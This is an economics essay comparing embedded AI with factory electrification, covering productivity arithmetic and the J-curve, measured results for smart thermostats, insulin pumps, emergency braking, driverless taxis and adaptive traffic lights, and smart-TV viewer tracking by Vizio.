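David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly while computers were spreading quickly. (The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.) Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's main explanation for the delay, that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable factory built for steam or water power. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs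 one industry at a time. Toolmakers were slow too, and Devine cites an engineer who complained in 1904 that nobody had yet designed machine tools solely for electric motors.

The productivity figures changed late and abruptly. In the series Devine used, output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. Output per hour of work rose by 72% in that decade. Electricity was not the only cause, since much else changed in American industry after the First World War.

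### How much came from the redesign

At a meeting in 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said that many owners were reporting 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures are probably too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and satisfied customers are more likely to come forward than disappointed ones.

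*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides much better evidence, using state reports to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Mills that switched to electricity raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. Their total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour, machinery and power, rose by about 9%. The mills had not started running more night shifts, and there was no clear sign that they were making more valuable cloth. Extra machinery explained little of the gain. By elimination, Damron credits a better arrangement of the machines, although the reports contain no floor plans to confirm this.

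Damron also compared mills that used only electricity with mills that used it alongside steam or water. The all-electric mills produced about 10% more per worker than mills without electricity. The partly electric mills produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is the closest thing to a direct test of adding electricity to an old plant, but it compares different mills instead of following each one through a conversion. Nearly all new mills after 1915 opened with electricity, so some of the all-electric mills' advantage may come from being new.

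Better-paid workers also benefited more. In the electrified mills, wages rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and by slightly less for the best-paid women. The lowest wages did not change.

Learning may explain less of the long delay than David thought. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries across large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Industries that needed a lot of power and were within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were already pulling ahead by 1900, and they changed their equipment and workforce within about ten years. The gains look slow in national figures because most places had no cheap electricity yet. This evidence suggests that industries can redesign production quickly once a new input is cheap and available.

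This result is hopeful for cognification because any object with an internet connection can already use a remote model. It also weakens the historical argument for the "normal technology" view, which expects AI to spread over decades. The remaining obstacle is the cost of replacing things that still work, since boilers, pumps and buildings last a long time.

Xiaomi's smart-home app resembles the motor in the basement at Taftville. Its language model makes fewer mistakes than the old rules did, but the lamps still do the same job. The equivalent of unit drive might be a building that can get by with a smaller boiler because its controller predicts demand and heats the rooms in turn. Adding a chip to the existing boiler would not produce that saving.

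### The arithmetic of small savings

There is a simple rule for estimating what an addition of this kind is worth:

gain ≈ share of total cost × proportional saving

Suppose electricity for pumping makes up 2% of a farm's costs, and a smart pump needs 10% less of it. The farm's total costs fall by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%. If the farm spends $100,000 a year, the pump saves $200.

For a whole economy, the rule is called Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) applies it to a loss instead of a gain. If a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by 2%. Producers make up the shortfall by buying more inputs at current prices, so the loss is about equal to the extra spending. The theorem holds for small changes, after the economy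 has had time to adjust.

Kelly could reply that there are many pumps, and savings do add up. If AI cut 10% from the cost of tasks that together made up half of all costs, the economy would gain 5%, but only once. Spread over ten years, that would add about half a percentage point to growth each year, which would be welcome but too small to call a second industrial revolution.

The same arithmetic would have produced a very poor forecast for a factory in 1900. According to Devine, energy was between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, and driving machines in groups typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. An accountant could therefore have promised a saving of at most about 0.75% of production costs. Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machinery, including shafts and maintenance, at probably about 5% of the total. Even free power could not have saved more than that, yet Damron's cotton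 mills gained about 9%.

### A low forecast and the replies to it

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied Hulten's theorem to AI in a 2024 paper called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks in the American economy, and judged that companies could profitably hand over about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% on labour, and labour made up 57% of the cost of the tasks in question. So:

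0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

This is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over a decade. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate somewhat, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay that disputes the forecast, gives it as about 0.06% a year. The effect on total output is a little larger, because higher productivity attracts investment. MIT Sloan reports that effect as close to 1% over ten years.

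The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's formula with newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. It keeps the 19.9% and 57% figures, drops the limit to profitable tasks, and replaces the 27% saving with a productivity boost of 175.1%. This gives a gain of 20% over ten years, about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate.

That figure seems too high even on its own assumptions, because it treats a 175% productivity boost as a cost saving of the same size. If people produce 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by 64%. With 64% in the formula, the gain is about 7%, or 1.7% if only 4.6% of tasks are worth handing over. How many tasks companies will find worth handing over therefore matters at least as much as how good the models are, and is harder to measure.

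A deeper objection is that the formula covers only existing tasks, done in their current order. No estimate of savings on coal would have included the Printing Office's forty extra presses. The theorem can account for such gains, but only if forecasters know about the redesign in advance. If they had known that motors would also make floor space, cranes and daylight more productive, they could have included those savings and got a larger answer.

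New products are even harder to include, since they have no share of today's costs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that as computers spread between 1978 and 1998, American firms that already existed in 1978 lost a net 5.69 million jobs, while firms founded in that year or later gained 43.13 million. By 1998 the newer firms employed 42% of all payroll employees. An estimate of what computers would save existing businesses would have left out all of these newer firms. However, many of them were surely restaurants and building firms that would have opened anyway, so the 42% shows how much an economy renews itself in twenty years, not how much computers contributed.

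Acemoglu knew that his estimate left out new tasks, and he warned that some of them, such as online manipulation, could be harmful. A television that collects data about its owner to sell advertising is also a new product, and its revenue raises measured output.

### The productivity J-curve

Even if companies do redesign their work, the benefit will at first tend not to show in the statistics. Syverson (2026) explains why in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group in Washington. He worked out the explanation earlier with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock.

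Imagine a factory where 100 workers make 100 pumps a day. The owner takes five of them off the line for a year to redesign the work around AI. The factory now makes 95 pumps a day with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 5%. Those five people are developing a better way of running the factory, which is valuable, but the accounts show only their wages. If they had spent the year putting up a new building, statisticians would have counted the building as output.

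A year later the five return to the line, and the new arrangement raises production to 108 pumps a day. Measured productivity jumps from 95 to 108, or nearly 14%. This overstates the improvement, because the factory could have made 100 all along, and part of the extra eight is a return on the redesign work, as it might have been on a new machine. Because the accounts never recorded the redesign as an asset, the whole gain appears as productivity growth. On a graph, measured productivity dips below true productivity and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

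Syverson reports that productivity could be understated for well over a decade with earlier technologies, with a cumulative error of more than 10%. But weak early figures are no evidence that a technology is succeeding, because a useless one that took up a lot of companies' staff time would produce the same dip. The two cases can be told apart only later, by whether the gains arrive.

The theory also applies best to companies that are reorganising. A company that fits smart thermostats in its offices and changes nothing else has made hardly any hidden investment, so the J-curve wouldn't explain a failure to cut its energy bill.

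### What the American figures show

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Growth fluctuated during the pandemic, probably because of how it was measured, and has been about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022. Syverson calculates that if the faster rate lasted ten years, output per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. That would be a substantial gain but not a record, since growth was nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, when businesses were finally getting results from computers.

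Syverson does not think anyone can credit AI with the faster productivity growth yet. It began some months before ChatGPT appeared, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. Americans had also started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI may have contributed since then, and he considers this more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

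Syverson also checked whether productivity had picked up most in the industries that use AI most. It had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing accounted for much of the weakness, because it improved a great deal while using little AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retailing, but Syverson admits that excluding a case because it doesn't fit is a risky way to reach a conclusion.

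Brynjolfsson was more confident about 2025. In a Financial Times article in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Official revisions had lowered the estimate of new jobs, while output stayed strong. He took this as a sign that the economy was moving out of the dip in the J-curve and starting to benefit from the earlier investment. He may be right, but one year is weak evidence because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Syverson, writing six months later, still thought it was too early to tell where the economy was on the curve.

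These figures cover all AI, including chatbots and programming tools, and none of them isolates AI embedded in objects. The industries that have adopted the most AI are information, finance and professional services, where people work mainly at screens. Mining, construction, hotels and restaurants, which use many pumps, boilers and refrigerators, have adopted the least. So even if AI did cause the whole improvement, most of it probably came from office work rather than smart objects. Output per hour also covers only paid work, so it doesn't include benefits at home, such as a warmer kitchen from a smart thermostat.

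### Where the comparison with electricity fails

A unit of electricity is the same whoever generates it. American factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 43% in 1919, when they bought the rest from utilities. Their motors ran equally well on generated or purchased power. AI models are not interchangeable. Xiaomi's own small model handled the company's commands much better than GPT-4o did. Because models differ, a manufacturer that changes its AI supplier has to test the product again.

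This also makes it hard to name a price. Kelly's 2016 price of six cents per hundred requests was for simple, fixed services, such as labelling the objects in a photograph. OpenAI's August 2025 price list gave prices per token. GPT-5 nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, cost $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, while the full GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. Suppose the farmer's pump consults a model every fifteen minutes, or 35,040 times a year. Each time, the model reads 2,000 tokens about the tank, the weather and electricity prices, and writes a 50-token answer.

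| Service | Cost of 100 requests | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as quoted by Kelly in 2016 | 6 cents | $21 |
| GPT-5 nano, short answer | 1.2 cents | $4 |
| GPT-5, short answer | 30 cents | $105 |
| GPT-5, with 600 tokens of reasoning first | 90 cents | $315 |

The cheapest option costs a fifth of Kelly's price and can do much more than label photographs, so his expectation that intelligence would become cheap has held up well. But the best answers in the table cost fifteen times his price, or $315 a year, which is more than the $200 the pump saves. A farmer would do better with the cheap model, or with a small program on the pump that costs nothing per decision. Electricity buyers never faced this choice, because there was no better kind of electricity for difficult jobs.

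AI also differs from electricity in that its suppliers can learn from how people use it. An old electricity meter recorded how much power a house used, but not what the power was used for. An AI supplier can use one household's corrections to improve the product for every other household, which could make the gains arrive faster than those from electricity. Kelly's forecast of two or three big suppliers relies on this network effect, which power stations did not get from selling more power.

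Finally, electricity makes no decisions. A motor turns when somebody closes a switch, and the judgement about when to close it stays with that person. Once a model makes the judgement, somebody has to check it or put up with its mistakes. Esposito and Zhang include this in their economic model, where a company hands a task to AI only if

cost of computing + cost of checking and correcting ≤ cost of a person doing the task

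If an hour's work costs $30 and checking the AI's version takes twenty minutes at the same wage, checking costs $10. The company can therefore save at most two thirds of the original cost, even if the AI is free. As computing gets cheaper, checking makes up more of the total cost, and further cuts in the price of computing save less.

Nobody will check a pump 96 times a day, so the farmer keeps the full saving but finds out about a bad decision only when the tank is empty or the motor has burnt out. If a new motor costs $400, replacing one uses up two years of savings.

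## What embedded intelligence has achieved where it was measured

The farmer's $200 a year is based on the assumption that a smart pump needs 10% less electricity. For a few cognified products, researchers have measured the benefit by comparing people who had the device with similar people who did not. In the most trustworthy studies, they assign the device at random, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The results range from no detectable benefit to several more hours a day of healthy blood sugar.

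### Thermostats in California and Ontario

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2019 the thermostat maker ecobee promised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling, while Nest promised 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. Ecobee's figure was relative to a house kept at one temperature day and night, so it overstates the savings for the many people who already turn the heating down by hand. Engineers working for Californian energy companies and regulators made much lower forecasts, which implied savings of 1.3% on all electricity and 4.0% on all gas for homes like those in the paper's experiment.

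Brandon and colleagues tested those forecasts with 1,385 households recruited in shopping malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. They offered a random half a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and the other half kept their existing thermostats. The device followed a weekly schedule, learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled, let residents control it by phone, and showed them how their settings compared with those of similar homes. Installers fitted it in 73% of the homes that received the offer. People who accept a free thermostat may be unusually keen to save, so the researchers based their estimate on the random offer and not on who accepted.

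Over 18 months of meter readings, the thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The gas result clearly rules out the 4% saving. The electricity result is less decisive because the published standard error implies a margin of nearly 4% either way. That seems wide enough to include a saving of 1.3%, although Brandon and colleagues report rejecting it with their fullest model.

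The thermostats' own logs suggest what went wrong. The temperatures that residents scheduled were, on average, in line with official advice. But residents overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually in favour of a setting that used more energy. When the researchers looked only at households with thrifty settings, they found roughly the savings that engineers had predicted. (Those households might have been thrifty with any thermostat, so this comparison doesn't have the authority of the random one.)

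A later experiment had much better results. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity on weekday afternoons, and in 2019 ecobee released a feature that responds to those prices. It cools the house slightly before the price rises, then lets it get 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than the owner's schedule while electricity is expensive. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) had ecobee invite a random group of existing customers to switch the feature on. They analysed 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group. Only 367 of those ended up running the feature, probably because the set-up screens asked for the customer's electricity company and tariff, and many people didn't know or skipped the question.

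Where the feature ran, it cut the air conditioner's running time in peak hours by 88%. That percentage is so large partly because the comparison homes ran their air conditioners for only about eight minutes in each peak hour, over a period that lasted until the end of September. The saving was 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, or about C$10 over the eight weeks. About two thirds of the homes became no less comfortable, mostly because nobody was in during the day. Air conditioners also ran harder at 6 a.m., just before prices first rose, which could create a new peak if enough homes did this at the same time.

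The two experiments measured different things, so their results are not rival estimates. Brandon and colleagues measured a home's whole energy use, while Blonz and colleagues measured how long one appliance ran during the most expensive hours. The Ontario customers had also chosen to buy a smart thermostat and share their data.

Still, who overrode whom helps explain the gap. In California the saving depended on residents choosing an energy-saving schedule and leaving it alone, and each time they felt cold they undid some of it. In Ontario the software overrode the residents, who then had to notice the warmth and turn the temperature back down. Blonz and colleagues found that people did this during the afternoon peak on only about 5% of summer days. On those days they cancelled the saving. The Californian study counted a broader kind of override, so its figure of 1.7 a day is not directly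 comparable.

Some of this may be inertia, since the set-up screen proposed a strength of 4 out of 5 and few customers changed it later. Blonz and colleagues doubt that inertia explains all of it, because most households had overridden their thermostat at some point and evidently knew how. People seem to have been mostly content to let the thermostat control the temperature when it made their homes only a fraction of a degree warmer.

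### A pump that adjusts its own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too little damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over the years, and too much can make someone lose consciousness within hours. An automated insulin delivery system controls the dose with a control loop. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a program predicts how the level will change, and a pump adjusts the dose. The program has to predict because insulin keeps working for hours after each dose. Engineers call most of these systems "hybrid" closed loops because the user still enters meals by hand.

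Researchers usually judge closed-loop insulin systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The best-known trial is Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues' *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), with 168 people aged 14 or over. Two thirds were randomly assigned to use a closed-loop system for six months. The rest used a pump and a glucose sensor without the program connecting them, so the trial isolates the effect of the added intelligence unusually well. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

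*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, found eleven randomised trials of these systems in young people, published between 2018 and 2023. One system tested was OpenAPS, which people with diabetes and their families designed on their own initiative and published so that others could build it.

Type 2 diabetes is far more common than type 1. The body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly, and many patients eventually need injections. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people. Automated delivery increased the time that patients' blood sugar stayed within the target range by 22 percentage points, or 5.3 hours a day, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

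That is twice the gain in the type 1 trial, but the two figures come from different patients and different comparisons. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues note in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) that trials in type 2 diabetes are few and often small. A larger trial, reported in Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues' *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), followed 319 adults for 13 weeks and found a smaller gain of 14 points, with glucose sensors in both groups.

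*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a Cambridge trial of a fully closed loop, which needs no information about meals, in 26 adults on dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the automated system and 20 on their usual treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% without it. However, during usual treatment the patients wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, so part of the gap could come from better information rather than automatic dosing.

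In the Cambridge trial, one case of severe low blood sugar also occurred during the automated period, while the program was not running. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that patients who rely on a device for dosing still need to know when it has stopped.

### Cars that brake for the driver

Automatic emergency braking measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Many cars have had only a collision warning, which takes the same measurements but leaves the braking to the driver. Comparing the two kinds of car is therefore close to a direct test of what happens when the device acts on its measurements by itself.

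In the United States, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) matches manufacturers' records of each car's equipment with police crash reports. The Taipei Times (2022) reported the partnership's findings from 12 million crashes in 13 states. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front 16% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking. Cars with both did so 49% less often.

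Of every 100 such crashes, the warning alone would prevent 16, and the warning and automatic braking together would prevent 49. Adding the braking would therefore prevent 33 of the 84 that the warning alone would not, or about two in five. But nobody assigned the equipment at random, and buyers who pay for automatic braking may drive more carefully or may have bought a car that is safer in other ways.

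A larger analysis in 2025 found the same 49% reduction. It covered 98 million vehicles of 168 models and 2.1 million relevant crashes, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reports in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* that the reduction was 46% for cars from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. A newer MITRE analysis found up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with the largest reduction in the latest cars.

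Systems meant to brake for pedestrians and cyclists have achieved much less, reducing frontal crashes with people outside cars by 9%. Sensors have much less time to detect a person stepping out between parked vans than a lorry slowing down ahead, and the person may be hard to distinguish from many other things.

### Cars without drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it calculates a reduction of 95%, to about three crashes from the 58 that human drivers would have had.

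No one can observe the crashes that human drivers would have had on those miles, so the company has to estimate them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They start with police crash records from the places where the taxis operate and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use. Then they divide the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles such vehicles travelled.

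Comparisons between Waymo's taxis and human drivers need to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers collide after each has driven 100 miles, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. When a Waymo taxi hits somebody else's car, the company's record shows one crashed taxi and only the taxi's own miles. Comparing that rate with crashes per mile for human drivers would make an equally safe taxi look twice as dangerous.

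Two adjustments follow. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the analysts raise the human rate to make up for the missing ones. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo:

1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) ≈ 0.82

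Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%. If American drivers report a larger share of crashes than in the national estimate, the allowance slightly overstates the taxis' advantage, but the conclusion holds without it.

The gains vary with the type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and the taxis had 15. For rear-end collisions, it predicts 169, and the taxis had 88. A carefully driven taxi can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

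The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study and handled the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Of the crashes that met this standard, 64 involved driverless Waymo taxis, in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost exactly the company's own figure.

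The results agree less when compared city by city. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Minor collisions may explain some of this difference. Teoh and colleagues also used the human crash rate for the whole urban area without giving extra weight to busy central districts, so they probably compared the taxis with people driving on easier streets. In Austin, the taxis crashed 4% more often than people, but they drove too few miles to support a firm conclusion.

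Waymo compares its taxis with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the taxis' crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The figures also leave out freeways.

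The taxis also drive many of their miles empty, on the way to the next passenger, when there is nobody inside to hurt. If a third of the miles were empty, the injury-crash rate per mile with a passenger would be about 1.0, a reduction of 73% compared with people driving themselves. The safety gain is large even after that adjustment. However, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other operator publishes its mileage.

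### Traffic lights in Pittsburgh

Ordinary traffic lights follow a timetable that engineers drew up from past traffic counts. In 2012 a team at Carnegie Mellon University installed an alternative called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and a computer at each junction calculates which order of green lights would get them through with the least delay. It then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way, and updates its plan every few seconds.

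In *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (2013), Smith, Barlow and colleagues tested a new traffic signal system by driving set routes under the old timings and again under the new system. They reported that journeys took about 25% less time with the new system and that drivers spent about 40% less time waiting. The team also estimated a 21% cut in emissions, calculated from the drives rather than measured at the exhaust.

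This evidence is weaker than that from the insulin trials. The system's developers tested it themselves, and some later founded a company to sell it. Traffic may have differed between the two sets of drives for other reasons, and a new timetable might have achieved some of the gain without cameras. The timed drives also didn't record how long pedestrians waited. Over several years, faster roads also tend to attract more cars.

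### Why some gains were so much larger

A plausible explanation is that embedded intelligence helps most when the device acts by itself and its goal is both measurable and the user's own, though this only partly fits the cases.

| Case | Does the device act by itself? | Whose goal is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, California | On a schedule, which residents often changed | Energy forecasters'; residents also wanted comfort | No detectable saving |
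| Thermostat, Ontario | Yes, at peak hours | Shared by customer and grid | 88% less air conditioning at peak |
| Insulin, type 1 diabetes | Yes, except for meals | User's | 2.6 more hours a day in range |
| Collision warning | No | User's | 16% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Warning with braking | Yes | User's | 49% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Pedestrian braking | Yes | Shared by driver and pedestrian | 9% fewer crashes with people outside cars |
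| Driverless taxis | Yes | Shared by passenger and other road users | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Traffic lights | Yes | City's and drivers' | About 25% shorter journeys |

The evidence is strongest for letting the device act. Collision warnings and automatic braking have the same goal and use much the same information, but most of the benefit comes from the braking. The type 1 diabetes trial also isolates the effect of letting the device act, because every participant had a sensor and a pump.

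A device's benefit depends on whether it measures the thing people hope to change, or at least something that moves closely with it. A thermostat measures temperature very well, but its control loop gets no feedback about the energy bill, so it can regulate temperature perfectly while the bill stays the same. An insulin system regulates blood glucose, which is the quantity doctors want to improve.

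That also changes what the Californian result means. A resident who turned up the heating from bed had a warmer room and may have been delighted with the thermostat. Brandon and colleagues measured energy because it was the reason for the subsidies, and nobody measured comfort. The thermostat may have served its users well even if it saved less energy than forecast.

Automatic pedestrian braking prevents few crashes, even though it has a clear goal that nearly all drivers share and acts without the driver. A device also has to be good at its task, which good intentions in the design don't guarantee.

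How badly people do the job unaided may matter as much as any of this. Drivers look away at the wrong moment, people can't adjust an insulin dose while asleep, and hardly anyone would change the thermostat twice every weekday to save 25 cents. But most people are good at setting a room to a comfortable temperature, so a machine can improve little there.

Eight results in different units can't show which explanation is right. The sample is also biased, since researchers study devices whose results they can count. A fridge that suggests recipes may be worth something to its owner, but no one has measured that value.

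### Who received the gains

The Californian experiment was open only to homeowners with central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. It therefore excluded tenants, who often can't replace a thermostat without their landlord's permission. Brandon and colleagues report that by 2019, 170 American energy companies were subsidising smart thermostats, and in 20 states more than half of all households could claim a rebate. Energy companies generally recover such costs through customers' bills, so some tenants were probably helping to pay for devices in other people's houses, without any measurable energy saving.

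Blonz and colleagues estimate that giving away 100,000 thermostats that offer the Ontario feature would cut demand by 8 to 11 megawatts late on a summer afternoon, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak hours. If the grid needs fewer such plants, customers without a smart thermostat should also benefit a little.

Automatic emergency braking began as an option on expensive cars. In the United States, 20 manufacturers then promised to make it standard on nearly all new light vehicles, and it is now common. People who buy fifteen-year-old cars will get it last, but they already benefit when the car behind them has it and stops in time.

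By Waymo's figures, its driverless taxis injured far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have, and those people paid nothing for the added safety. But the service operates in only eleven American cities, and the estimated gain depends on each ride replacing one with a human driver, whereas a passenger who would otherwise have walked or taken the bus adds a car to the street.

Nearly all of the benefit of an automated insulin pump goes to the person wearing it, and access depends on who pays. England's National Health Service began offering hybrid closed-loop systems to many people with type 1 diabetes in 2024. Americans rely on their insurance, and those without good coverage have to pay thousands of dollars for the pump and then keep paying for sensors and supplies. In much of the world, people struggle to afford insulin itself.

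## Who controls a device and its data after it is sold

The Ontario thermostats saved money because ecobee could send a new feature to devices that people had already bought. A manufacturer can use the same connection to collect data, show advertisements or withdraw a feature, so the maker of a tethered product keeps some control over it after the sale, unlike the maker of a hand drill. If the smart pump depends on its maker's servers, the farmer owns the motor and the pipes, but the maker chooses the program that runs them and can change it later.

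The connection also changes how the maker earns money. A company that sells an ordinary pump is paid once, but with a tethered pump it can also charge a monthly fee, sell advertising or sell the readings. Television makers have gone furthest in this direction. The American brand Vizio sold its televisions for less than they cost to produce and made its gross profit from advertising and services, according to *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026).

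### From the screen to the advertiser

Most smart televisions can identify what is on their screens by a method called automatic content recognition. Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, recorded the internet traffic of Samsung and LG televisions to find out how it works in practice. By the makers' own documentation, a Samsung television captures what it is showing twice a second and an LG one a hundred times a second. Software on the television reduces each capture to a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture or sound. The television then sends the fingerprints off in batches. Samsung's sets seemed to do this once a minute, which makes 120 captures per batch, and LG's every 15 seconds, which makes 1,500. (The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers inferred this from its timing and volume.)

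A server compares the fingerprints with those of known films, programmes and advertisements. When they match, the company knows what the household watched and when. The programme can come from almost any source. Anselmi and colleagues found heavy recognition traffic even when the television was only a screen for a laptop or games console.

The best public record of what happens after a device is sold is the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, filed it against Vizio together with New Jersey officials. According to the complaint, Vizio had stated that it captured up to 100 billion data points a day from more than 10 million televisions, or about 10,000 from each. It kept the data indefinitely.

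According to the FTC, Vizio supplied the data for three uses. From 2014, companies that measure audiences received a record of what each television had shown, under a permanent identifying number. From 2015, companies that study advertising also received the household's internet address, so they could check whether anyone there had visited a firm's website after its ad appeared on the television. From 2016, advertisers could use the viewing history to choose which ads to show on the household's phones and computers.

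Vizio also passed internet addresses to a data broker, which matched each one to a household and gave the buyers details about that household. These could include age, sex, income, marital status, education and home value. Vizio's contracts forbade buyers to identify anyone by name, but this gave limited protection because an advertiser can reach somebody's phone without knowing their name.

In February 2014 Vizio began remotely installing the recognition software on televisions that had been sold without it. Vizio displayed a notice on the screen for one minute, saying that the privacy policy had changed and that a feature called "Smart Interactivity" was now on, but not mentioning viewing data. The settings menu described the feature as a source of programme suggestions, but most of the televisions had offered none for more than two years.

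Vizio settled for $2.2 million, about 20 cents for each of the 11 million connected televisions it had sold. According to the FTC, Vizio also had to delete the data collected before March 2016 and get clear consent in future. The settlement left the business intact, and Walmart, which sells a lot of advertising, later bought Vizio for $2.3 billion.

### How hard it is to refuse

Owners can switch the recognition off, and the switch seems to work. Anselmi and colleagues found that traffic to the recognition servers stopped when they opted out. Côté (2026) tested 15 devices in *Testing Smart TV Tracking* and got the same result on Samsung, LG and Sony televisions. On the other televisions he couldn't separate the recognition data from the rest of the traffic, so he couldn't determine whether the setting worked.

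The two tests differ on Netflix. Anselmi and colleagues found no sign that the televisions identified its programmes, while Côté recorded regular bursts of data to a Samsung recognition server while Netflix was playing. They may both be right, because the bursts went to a kind of address that Anselmi and colleagues thought carried routine logs rather than fingerprints.

The setting that stops a television from tracking what its owner watches can be hard to find. The Markup's *Your Smart TV Knows What You're Watching* (2023) counted 27 clicks to turn off tracking on an LG television. In 2026, Côté found that six brands used six different names for the feature, including "Interactive Service" and "Enhanced Viewing Service". Roku first mentioned the tracking to buyers in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the remote control's microphone. Vizio asked for permission, but owners who refused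 to share their activity data got no apps, and those who accepted and later changed their minds had to reset the whole television.

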